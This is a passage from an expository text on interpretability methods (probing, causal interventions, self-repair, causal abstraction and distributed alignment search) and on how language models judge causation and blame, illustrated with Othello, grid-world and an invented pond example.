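Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, reduced the error to 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself. But the same kind of probe misclassified 26% of squares on an untrained network, so training must have put the board into a form the probe could read.

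Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the current player, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour.

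Garg's baseline supports the newer interpretation, that the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour. A program that used only who had placed each disc, and ignored all later colour changes, got 80% of colours right, compared with 74% for the linear colour probe. For "mine" and "yours", the program scored 81% and the linear probe 99%.

To test whether the network used its internal board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They let the network finish its computation, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, counting both illegal moves that the network predicted and legal moves that it missed. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards.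 For altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average after the edit was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations at each layer.

The network uses its internal representation of the board, but perhaps not for every prediction. From about halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network may have several ways of reaching the same prediction. Evidence that a network uses one variable therefore doesn't rule out that it also uses others.

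### Causal probing step by step

In causal probing, such as the Othello experiments, researchers find a representation, change it and measure the output. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, examined how well methods for changing the representation work. They used BERT, a 2018 language model, and sentences with a missing verb, such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular, even though the plural "keys" is closer.

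1. Find: run BERT on many sentences, save the activations at the blank and train a probe to read whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Change: use the probe to alter the activations so that they represent a plural subject.
3. Measure: put the altered activations back, let BERT finish and see whether it now prefers "lock".

If the edit changes the verb, BERT seems to rely on the subject's grammatical number. But the edit might also have altered what the activations record about "keys". Canby and colleagues check for this with validation probes, which they train on separate sentences where the numbers of the two nouns are unrelated.

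Completeness measures how fully the edit changed its target. For an edit that should make the subject plural, it is the probability that the validation probe then gives to "plural". Selectivity measures how well the edit left other properties alone. It is 1 minus the change in another property's probe reading, as a fraction of the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

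reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose an edit leads the validation probe to give "plural subject" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The edit also lowers another probe's probability that the nearer noun is plural from 0.7 to 0.35. That probability could have fallen by at most 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. The ordinary average would be 0.70, but a low score on either measure lowers the harmonic mean more. An edit that did nothing would have perfect selectivity but, if its completeness were 0, a reliability of 0.

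Canby and colleagues compared six methods. Some change a property to its other value, while others try to remove it altogether. At their most reliable settings, the methods scored as follows in BERT's last layer:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Change, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Change, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
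| AutoAttack | Change, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Change, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer, so an auditor can't rely on one method throughout a network. The nonlinear methods were best in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was best in the last three.

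Removal did worst in nearly every layer, although INLP and AlterRep use the same trained classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because every English subject is either singular or plural. An edit can turn "boy" into "boys", but removing number leaves activations that correspond to no possible input. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because the validation probes were never trained on such activations and may be unreliable on them.

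More reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. BERT normally chose the right form 98.6% of the time, and at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. We would expect this if BERT uses the subject's number. But in this test the altered activations went straight to the final prediction step, so we can learn little from the result about the earlier layers.

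### Deciding what to look for

Canby and colleagues knew from English grammar which variable mattered. Jin and Rinard's latent causal probing takes candidate variables from a causal model of how the training text was produced. The candidates are the variables that helped determine the text but never appear in it.

Jin and Rinard trained a network with 350 million parameters on a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each example contained the starting grid, the final grid and a list of actions such as "move" and "turn right", but not the grids that the actions produced in between. If the network had learned how the text came about, its activations should represent these missing grids. They therefore probed the activations for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action.

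The causal model also suggests a control. Jin and Rinard kept the network and the programs the same but recalculated the missing grids under altered rules, in which "turn right" turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward and "move" turned it right. A probe that computed the grids entirely by itself would be equally accurate under both sets of rules, so any higher accuracy under the original rules must come from what the network learned.

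For grids after six to ten actions, which the network had seen as final grids in training, the most powerful probe was right about 51% of the time, 15 percentage points better than with the altered rules. For shorter and longer sequences it was right about 58% of the time, but only 7 points better than with the altered rules. Because of this smaller advantage, the higher score was weaker evidence that the network had learned anything. Every probe tested, including the linear one, did better with the original rules than with the altered ones.

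To use this method, an auditor must work out what the text would have been under different rules. That is possible for a toy programming language, but nobody has a causal model of all the text used to train a commercial language model. The experiment also involves no edits, so it shows that the network learned about the missing grids but not that it uses this information to write programs.

### Decodable beliefs and actual moves

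An agent can represent its situation correctly and still act as if it did not. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At each step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The study covers 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

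The researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred how much it valued each state from its choices. Given the decoded beliefs, the belief–action gap is the expected value the model loses by not choosing the best action. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in cell A and 20% that it is in cell B. Going right is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 1.6. Going up is worth 1 from either cell. If the model goes up, the gap is 0.6.

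Okcu and colleagues measured the gap when they made the model choose immediately and again after it had reasoned. They tested the probes on states that the probes had not trained on:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Probe accuracy: has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe accuracy: door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe accuracy: exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
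| Probe accuracy: position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After reasoning, the model's actions more closely matched the beliefs that probes decoded from it, even though the probes decoded those beliefs less accurately. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the improvement did not come simply from a more precise estimate of the state. In three examples, the model's output correctly stated that a wall blocked its way, but the model still walked into the wall.

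The size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table. The inferred values predicted the model's moves only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. If those values are wrong, a move that fits the model's actual values can look like a mistake, so part of the fall in the gap may come from better estimates of those values. The prompt also stated whether the model had the key, so a perfect score for reading that fact from the activations is unimpressive.

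Replacing the model's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision had a strong effect. The model then gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action that went with the replacement reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the action it had originally chosen.

Okcu and colleagues mostly failed to redirect a model's actions by editing its activations. They pushed the activations towards a particular action at a point near the end of the reasoning where a probe could read how settled the model's choice was. The model took that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision redirected the action in 20.8% of cases at best. But the probe had read how settled the choice was rather than which action the model favoured, so these edits may have targeted the wrong information.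 Because the edits aimed at the action itself, they also do not show whether the position or key status decoded from the model drives its moves. The researchers say that the failures do not show that the information is unused.

### Edits that damage other information

An edit can change the output by disturbing something other than its target. This is hardest to avoid when two properties usually occur together. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language model that produces only two verbs, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. Anyone who knows which verb it is also knows whether it is singular or plural. Removing every trace of grammatical number from the activations would therefore also remove the verb's meaning, and we could not tell which loss had changed the output.

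Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by recombining activations. They split each activation into a part for grammatical number and a remainder, then pair the number part from one context with the remainder from another. In a good split, the number part contains all the information about number and nothing else, and the remainder keeps everything except number. This approach let them control whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs, but they could not control grammatical gender in French.

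Validation probes also help, but only for properties that researchers thought to check. A random edit of the same size, as in the grid-world study, shows how much disturbance alone changes the output. Researchers can also use interchange interventions, which copy real activations instead of constructing artificial ones.

### Networks that compensate

Removing part of a network may barely change the output even if the network normally uses that part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the output of single layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. Later layers changed their own output in response. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, this restored about 70% of the support that the model's preferred answer had lost.

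Removing a part of the network is a but-for test. As with Suzy and Billy's rocks, the test can fail because something else produces the outcome instead. One remedy, which resembles Halpern and Pearl's, is to hold the other parts at their original values and measure the removed part's direct effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare this direct effect with the actual result of removal. If a part directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. However, the direct effect leaves out whatever a part contributes through later layers.

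Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in models of many sizes. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss, and it varied greatly from one word to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from a routine step that rescales the activations, rather than from a specialised backup. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the signal in these neurons, the researchers varied its strength from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much various later parts of the network contributed to the correct verdict. For most of these parts, the result was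 close to a straight line:

contribution = *a* + *g* × signal strength

If *g* is negative, the part counteracts the main signal. For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *g* is −1.5, the part opposes the verdict by 1 in normal operation and supports it by 0.5 when the signal is absent. Someone who tested only the full removal of the signal might conclude that a backup had switched on, even though the part followed the same rule in both cases.

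Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at half strength with a median error of 9% of each part's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The studies covered different tasks and parts of the networks, so a simple rule for true-or-false verdicts may not account for all the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw in ordinary text.

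An auditor can guard against compensation by varying a signal in steps and watching how later parts of the network respond. The auditor may also need to repeat the edit. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at only one layer of the Othello network, the next layer changed it back, so they repeated the edit at each later layer until it lasted.

### How the variables are connected

Finding the variables a network uses doesn't show how they are connected. Suppose a medical network represents both blood pressure and resistance to a disease, and editing either one changes its prediction of survival. The network might infer resistance from blood pressure and then predict survival from resistance, or it might compute the two separately and combine them to predict survival. A network of either kind could pass every test described so far.

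To tell them apart, we could edit blood pressure and then use a probe to read resistance, which should change only in the first network. With ten variables there are 45 pairs to check, and testing each pair would not show how several variables combine to produce the output. To learn that, researchers need to write down a complete causal model of the computation and test its predictions by changing several variables at once.

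## How can a whole causal hypothesis be tested against a network's computation?

Knowing every number in a neural network doesn't explain how it reaches an answer. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe the aim of interpretability as finding a simpler algorithm that people can follow and that is true of the network, rather than a "just-so" story. They call a simple causal model a causal abstraction of a network if it correctly predicts what happens when we intervene on the network.

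In symbols, let *i* be an intervention on the network and ω(*i*) the corresponding intervention on the simple model. Let τ translate a state of the network into values for the model's variables. The abstraction is exact if, for every such *i*,

τ(network after *i*) = model after ω(*i*).

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not tell us where the network represents each variable. For that we need an alignment map, which gives each variable its own part of the network's state. A test then has four steps:

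1. Write down a causal model with a few variables and a rule for each.
2. Choose an alignment map.
3. Run an interchange intervention. Give the network one input, the source, and save the part of its state that is supposed to stand for a variable. Give it another input, the base, replace the same part with the saved one, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same change in the causal model and compare the two outputs.

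Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the outputs match.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with a variable for carrying the one. The base is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. If we move "no carry" from the source to the base, the causal model answers 32 instead of 42. If the network also answers 32 after the swap, that is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

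### A test of a judgment about blame

The same method could test a verdict about who made a difference. In this invented example, Ann and Ben can each tip waste into a pond, and a network reads the story and answers whether Ann made the difference to the fish dying. The hypothesis has five yes-or-no variables:

- *A*: Ann tips her waste.
- *B*: Ben tips his waste.
- *R*: one load is enough to kill the fish.
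- *S*: the fish would have died without Ann's waste. The rule is *S* = *B* and *R*.
- *V*: the verdict that Ann made the difference. The rule is *V* = *A* and not *S*.

This is the but-for test. An auditor who thought the network used another definition of a cause would write different rules.

In the base story, Ann and Ben each tip in 6 litres, and the fish die if the pond receives 10 litres or more. It took both loads to kill them, so *S* is false and the verdict is "yes". The source story is the same except that 5 litres is enough to kill the fish. Ben's load was enough, so *S* is true and the verdict is "no". If the hypothesis is right, moving *S* from source to base will change the network's answer about the base story from "yes" to "no", even though the text of that story stays the same.

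Ben acts in both stories. If the part we moved recorded only what Ben did, the swap would replace "Ben acted" with "Ben acted" and the answer would stay "yes". A reversal therefore rules out that explanation, but the part might still record *R*, or simply the verdict. Other source stories can separate these possibilities. The table gives the predicted answer about the base story after each swap, depending on what the part really records:

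| Source story | Records *S* | Records Ben's act | Records *R* | Records the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act, one load is enough | no | yes | no | no |
| Only Ann acts, one load is enough | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Only Ben acts, it takes two loads | yes | yes | yes | no |

No two columns are the same, so the three swaps together distinguish all four possibilities.

An even stronger test uses two stories with the same verdict. In the base story, both Ann and Ben act and one load is enough, while in the source story only Ben acts and it takes two loads. The right answer is "no" for both stories, but combining Ann's act from the base with the false *S* from the source should give "yes". The network can't get that answer by copying a verdict, because neither story's verdict is "yes".

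These swaps test only how the network uses *S*. To test where *S* comes from, we can start with the story where both act and one load is enough. We replace the part for Ben's act with its state from a story in which Ben does nothing. *S* should become false, and the answer should change from "no" to "yes". We then repeat the swap while holding the part for *S* at its original value. If Ben's act affects the answer only through *S*, the answer should be "no" again. If it is still "yes", Ben's act also affects the answer by another route, and the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

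*Compared to What?* (2026) warns that changing a fact in a prompt also changes its words, so an apparent effect of a patient's gender might come from the particular phrase that conveys it. The first base and source stories above differ only in a number, so the part we moved might record "10" or "5" rather than *S*. To check, we could keep the lethal amount at 10 litres in some pairs and have Ann and Ben tip in either 6 or 12 litres each. We could also describe the amounts in several ways.

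The score also needs a baseline. If the hypothesis predicts a changed answer for half of the pairs, a swap that has no effect will score 50%.

### Learning the alignment map

The simplest alignment map assigns each variable to a group of neurons. This often fails because networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Suppose a layer has two activations, whose sum encodes *S* and whose difference encodes the weather. The activations are 1 and 1 for the base story (sum 2, difference 0), and 5 and 3 for the source story (sum 8, difference 2). Copying only the first activation to the base gives 5 and 1, which changes both variables (sum 6, difference 4). To copy only *S*, we set both activations to 4, which gives a sum of 8 and keeps the difference at 0.

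Taking the sum and difference of two numbers is the same, apart from scale, as rotating the axes by 45 degrees. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. DAS starts with a random rotation, applies it to the base and source states, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the causal model's prediction and adjusts the rotation to make a match more likely. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that this process changes only the alignment, not the network or the causal model.

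An early success involved a puzzle from animal psychology. A network is given two pairs of objects and must output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different objects. A pair of circles is therefore like a pair of squares, but not like a circle paired with a square. The hypothesis was that the network compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that researchers could not match this hypothesis to any groups of neurons until they rotated a layer's activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits work from 2023 with making the method practical for large language models.

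### Results on language models

The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares ways of locating causal variables, using only questions that the model answers correctly. One hypothesis is that the model answers a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the right answer and then looking up the letter at that position. Suppose the base has options A to D with the fourth one correct, and the source has options K to N with the second one correct. Moving the position from source to base should produce B, the second letter in the base, while moving the letter itself should produce L.

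In November 2025, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported the results of an open competition on the same benchmark. The one team that entered this part had added non-linear steps to DAS. These are the interchange intervention accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, each in the layer where the method did best:

| Variable | Swapping the whole state | DAS | Best non-linear version |
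|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Continent a city is in | 62% | 83% | 89% |
| Language of a city | 57% | 70% | 79% |
| Country a city is in | 53% | 64% | 79% |
| Carrying the one | 45% | 65% | 65% |

The city tests are demanding because half of the prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should not change. Replacing one city's country with another's should change the answer about the country but not the answer about the language.

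The score for the right answer's position is good evidence that Llama uses something like that variable, at least on simple questions about the colours of objects. But that score comes from the best layer, so it overstates the method's success. The average over layers was 77%. On school science questions, DAS reached 84% for the same variable.

The result for the carry variable was poor, and in Gemma 2 2B it was no better than chance. Yet Llama gets almost all such sums right. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Either way, when a network does a task well, that is weak evidence that it uses the textbook method, and the same is true when a network gives sensible verdicts about blame.

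DAS has an advantage over most rival methods because it learns from the causal model's predictions. Sparse autoencoders, a popular technique that splits activations into many features without being told what to look for, were no better than individual neurons at locating these variables. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that a newer method, which describes activations by the local region they fall in, consistently beats methods that learn features without such guidance and is often competitive with those that have it.

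Researchers usually take a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) does. But Arad and colleagues were wary of the higher scores in their own competition, because a flexible map might learn the causal variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They called for more controls.

### When every network matches every algorithm

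Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned this worry into a theorem. If we place no limit on the alignment map, any network that meets five conditions matches any algorithm for its task perfectly under interchange interventions. The conditions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
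- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The pond example shows roughly why this happens. Every story produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map could identify the story, compute *S* itself and label the state accordingly. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered labels back into activations. Since some state leads to "yes" and another to "no", the map can output whichever state produces the verdict that the hypothesis predicts. The match would be perfect even if the network had never computed *S*, because the map would have computed it instead.

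A map could exist in theory but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They first used a small network that solved the puzzle about pairs. With a rotation as the map, the network matched the two-comparison hypothesis well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where each step of the computation happened. That pattern disappeared with a non-linear map, because the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A sufficiently complicated map also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

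They then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is Juana. They hypothesized that the model has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, this hypothesis matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training began.

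The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the map. One hypothesis about the pairs puzzle is that the network copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the network's activations seemed to contain the object's identity.

The result means that researchers learn nothing about a network from a perfect match if they allow any map. But with only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way.

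### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply is to use only rotations and other linear maps. This is convenient, and it also favours variables in a form the network could use, because later layers can easily read information that a linear function can extract. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds the practical reason that a linear edit has a definite size, which we can compare with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

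The Pythia results also support the restriction to linear maps. These maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores during training rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But the scores sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have partly learned the task itself. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representations on this evidence but admit they can't formally justify the preference.

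Linear maps could also miss real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a form no linear map can separate. However, they know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores this way.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), written a year later by a partly overlapping team, identifies a more serious problem. It shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like one causal variable, even when one direction distinguishes the inputs without affecting the output in question and the other affects the output without distinguishing the inputs.

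Their example is a language model that uses the correct verb after a singular or plural subject. Suppose one of its activations records the subject's gender, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and doesn't affect the verb. A second activation makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. With invented numbers, "the man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so the verb is correctly singular for both.

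Now suppose the alignment map uses the sum and difference of the two activations, as in the earlier example. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. If we copy the woman's sum to the man's sentence and keep the man's difference of −0.5, the activations become (0, 0.5). The second activation is now positive, so the verb becomes plural. The map created this apparent connection between women and plural verbs.

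Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such false features exist whenever a network has a direction of each kind and the inputs are well enough separated. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also find the false gender rule in a real model, Pythia 1B, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates.

The same kind of map controlled the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations alone had largely failed. To check whether the map had found the carry variable, the researchers moved the activations to many points in its two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Ordinary sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. To change an answer by 10, the researchers had to move the activations at right angles to the difference between the groups. When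 they ran the same test on a variable that the language model does use, whether a subject is singular or plural, the ordinary sentences lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

They also removed the two-dimensional space. Llama's accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random spaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. So the model could add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. Other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss, as networks often do, so the researchers call this strong evidence rather than proof.

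An auditor could make the same mistake about *S*. The network might contain a record of whether the fish would have died anyway but not use it. A linear map could still connect that record to a direction that controls the verdict, and every swap in the pond example might then come out as predicted. Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the easiest ways to produce false matches, but the auditor still has to remove the supposed variable and check whether ordinary verdicts get worse.

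### Requiring the match to hold for new inputs

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on unfamiliar ones, so testing it on such examples is a useful control. Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, and the scores were low. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because a perfect map for one set of inputs may exist even if nobody could learn it from a sample.

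A test on new inputs is stronger when they differ more from the inputs used to train the map. The maps that matched untrained networks passed a test on new sentences with familiar names, and the false carry variable passed on sums that the map had not seen. An auditor who trained a map on stories about ponds should therefore test it on stories about fires, votes and broken machines, with new names and new ways of saying that one contribution was enough. Even then, a false feature might pass if both of the directions it combines are present in all these stories.

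Geiger, Harding and Icard think generalisation matters for a deeper reason, which is that we usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't observed. If a child solves the pairs puzzle with shapes and faces by making two comparisons, we expect the child to solve it with arrows pointing up and down too. A child who fails with arrows was not using a general idea of sameness. They cite work by Jing Huang and others in which causal variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

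This suggests a stricter test for the pond hypothesis than a high score. The auditor could use the state of *S* to predict the network's verdicts on new kinds of story, including its mistakes, and check the predictions. A purely invented map would not easily yield correct predictions, although the test still wouldn't tell us in advance which maps to allow.

### Asking what the variable represents

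The theorem resembles an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states will do. Some philosophers replied that the mapping must also preserve causes and counterfactuals. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of the argument because its mappings do preserve them.

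They illustrate the difficulty with two circuits for the pairs puzzle. One compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. The other compares the objects in the first pair and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects at once. We can describe the second circuit as if it also compared the second pair, because the first comparison and the final answer together determine what the result would be. Described this way, it matches the first circuit under every intervention. But intervening on the supposed comparison means rewriting part of the circuit, not just setting one of its existing variables, and many people would deny that the circuit makes the comparison at all.

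One way to explain the denial is that nothing in the second circuit represents whether the second pair is the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. For *S* in the pond example, they would be:

- Information: the part's state depends on whether the fish would have died without Ann's waste.
- Use: the network uses that information to reach its verdict.
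- Misrepresentation: the part can be wrong, as when confusing wording puts it in the "would have died anyway" state for a story in which it took both loads.

Cases where the part misrepresents a story are especially useful for an audit. If the part takes the wrong value and the network gives the wrong verdict which that value implies, the hypothesis explains an error that the correct rules alone would not predict.

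These conditions alone do not settle the dispute. A flexible enough map can make almost anything carry information, and the dispute over parasite features is about whether the network uses that information. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map gives a match, because the match would let us control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. They argue that a good explanation needs a map that fits how the network works and learns, and they expect the right restrictions on the map to differ between kinds of system and task. This is a reasonable answer to the theorem, but it leaves an auditor without a general rule for choosing the map.

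The replies work best together. An auditor could use a linear map, run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights, test on unfamiliar stories and check that removing the variable damages ordinary verdicts. A hypothesis that passed all these tests could still be wrong, but the auditor would have checked for every kind of false match described here.

### From the network's variables to the world's causes

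If the pond hypothesis passes, the auditor may conclude that, for stories like those tested, the network works out whether the fish would have died without Ann's waste and uses the result to decide whether Ann made the difference. If the score was 91%, this conclusion is approximate, and the remaining 9% may follow another rule. Sutter and colleagues also cite work by Maxime Méloux and others showing that several algorithms can match the same network, so the auditor should test plausible rival hypotheses too.

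A network can match the hypothesis and still be wrong about real ponds. The test stories state how much waste kills the fish, so the network only has to compare that amount with Ben's load. When somebody asks about a real pond, the network may have to supply the amount itself. If it uses 5 litres when the true figure is 10, it will treat Ben's 6 litres as enough to kill the fish and wrongly answer that Ann made no difference, even though it still computes the verdict from *S* as hypothesized.

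To draw a conclusion about real causes, the auditor also needs evidence that the part of the network matching *S* represents what would have happened to the fish, and that its value is correct. To represent this, the part must respond to the relevant facts however a story expresses them. The auditor can check the value only by finding out how much waste it takes to kill the fish.

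## Do language models' judgments of harm and responsibility rest on a coherent causal model?

The pond hypothesis is invented, and studies of real language models rarely test such specific hypotheses. In most studies, researchers give the model a story, ask who caused the outcome or how much blame someone deserves, and compare its answers with people's. A language model can disagree with people and still have a coherent causal model, like the judge who names both children as causes of the broken merry-go-round horse. It can also match people's verdicts by imitation while giving contradictory answers about what would have happened otherwise. An auditor who uses these studies therefore has to work out which disagreements come from errors about causes and which from different norms.

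### Stories from psychology experiments

Nie and colleagues made one of the first systematic comparisons in 2023. Besides its 144 stories about causation, their MoCa dataset has 62 moral stories from four more papers, which ask whether someone's choice was permissible. These vary five factors:

- whether the harm is a means to the person's goal or a side effect;
- whether the harm would have happened anyway;
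- whether the person uses physical force, such as a push;
- whether the person benefits or only others do;
- whether the person acts on the source of the danger or on its potential victims.

A model could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each story, and "ambiguous" matched people's judgments if between 40% and 60% of them said yes. GPT-4 did best, matching people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. Always answering "no" would have matched people on 35% of the causal stories, and always answering "ambiguous" would have matched them on 47% of the moral stories. On stories where people mostly agreed, GPT-4's AUC was 0.74 for moral stories but only 0.61 for causal ones.

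To estimate how much weight a model or a group of people gave to a factor, Nie and colleagues subtracted one average from another:

weight = (share of "yes" answers when the factor is present) − (share when it is absent)

Researchers found that people were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal than when it was normal. Abnormality had a larger effect on the judgments of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and almost no effect on those of several small models. People were more inclined to call an event a cause if it broke a rule than if it was merely unusual, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT showed the opposite tendency.

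These weights are rough because psychologists wrote the stories for separate experiments. Stories with abnormal events may therefore differ from the rest in other ways, such as whether the outcome needed both causes.

When the larger models disagreed with people, it was probably not because they had misread the stories. Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain 20 each of their answers that differed from people's. GPT-4 never misstated the facts of a story, while the much smaller text-curie-001 did so 11 times. Given a few examples, the older model text-davinci-002 also labelled causal factors in the stories, such as whether an event was abnormal or a cause was an omission, with 85.5% accuracy, even though its verdicts often differed from people's. But neither check shows whether the models had worked out what would have happened without the event.

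*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a harder test, reuses some of the causal stories in a task that also includes logic questions about necessary and sufficient causes, such as whether the last drop added to a tank was necessary for the tank to overflow. A single score for the task therefore combines agreement with people and formal reasoning. The researchers also kept making each task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%, so a low score partly reflects their choice of questions. Studies with new stories reveal more about later models.

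### Who is to blame when a team fails?

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues used a box-lifting game to separate several possible reasons for blaming someone. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, they gave three GPT models 55 scenarios from an imaginary game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. A contestant's strength is the most force they can exert, and their effort is the share of that strength they use, so the force they exert equals strength times effort. The pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight. The prompt gave the model all these figures, and the model rated from 0 to 10 how much credit or blame one contestant deserved.

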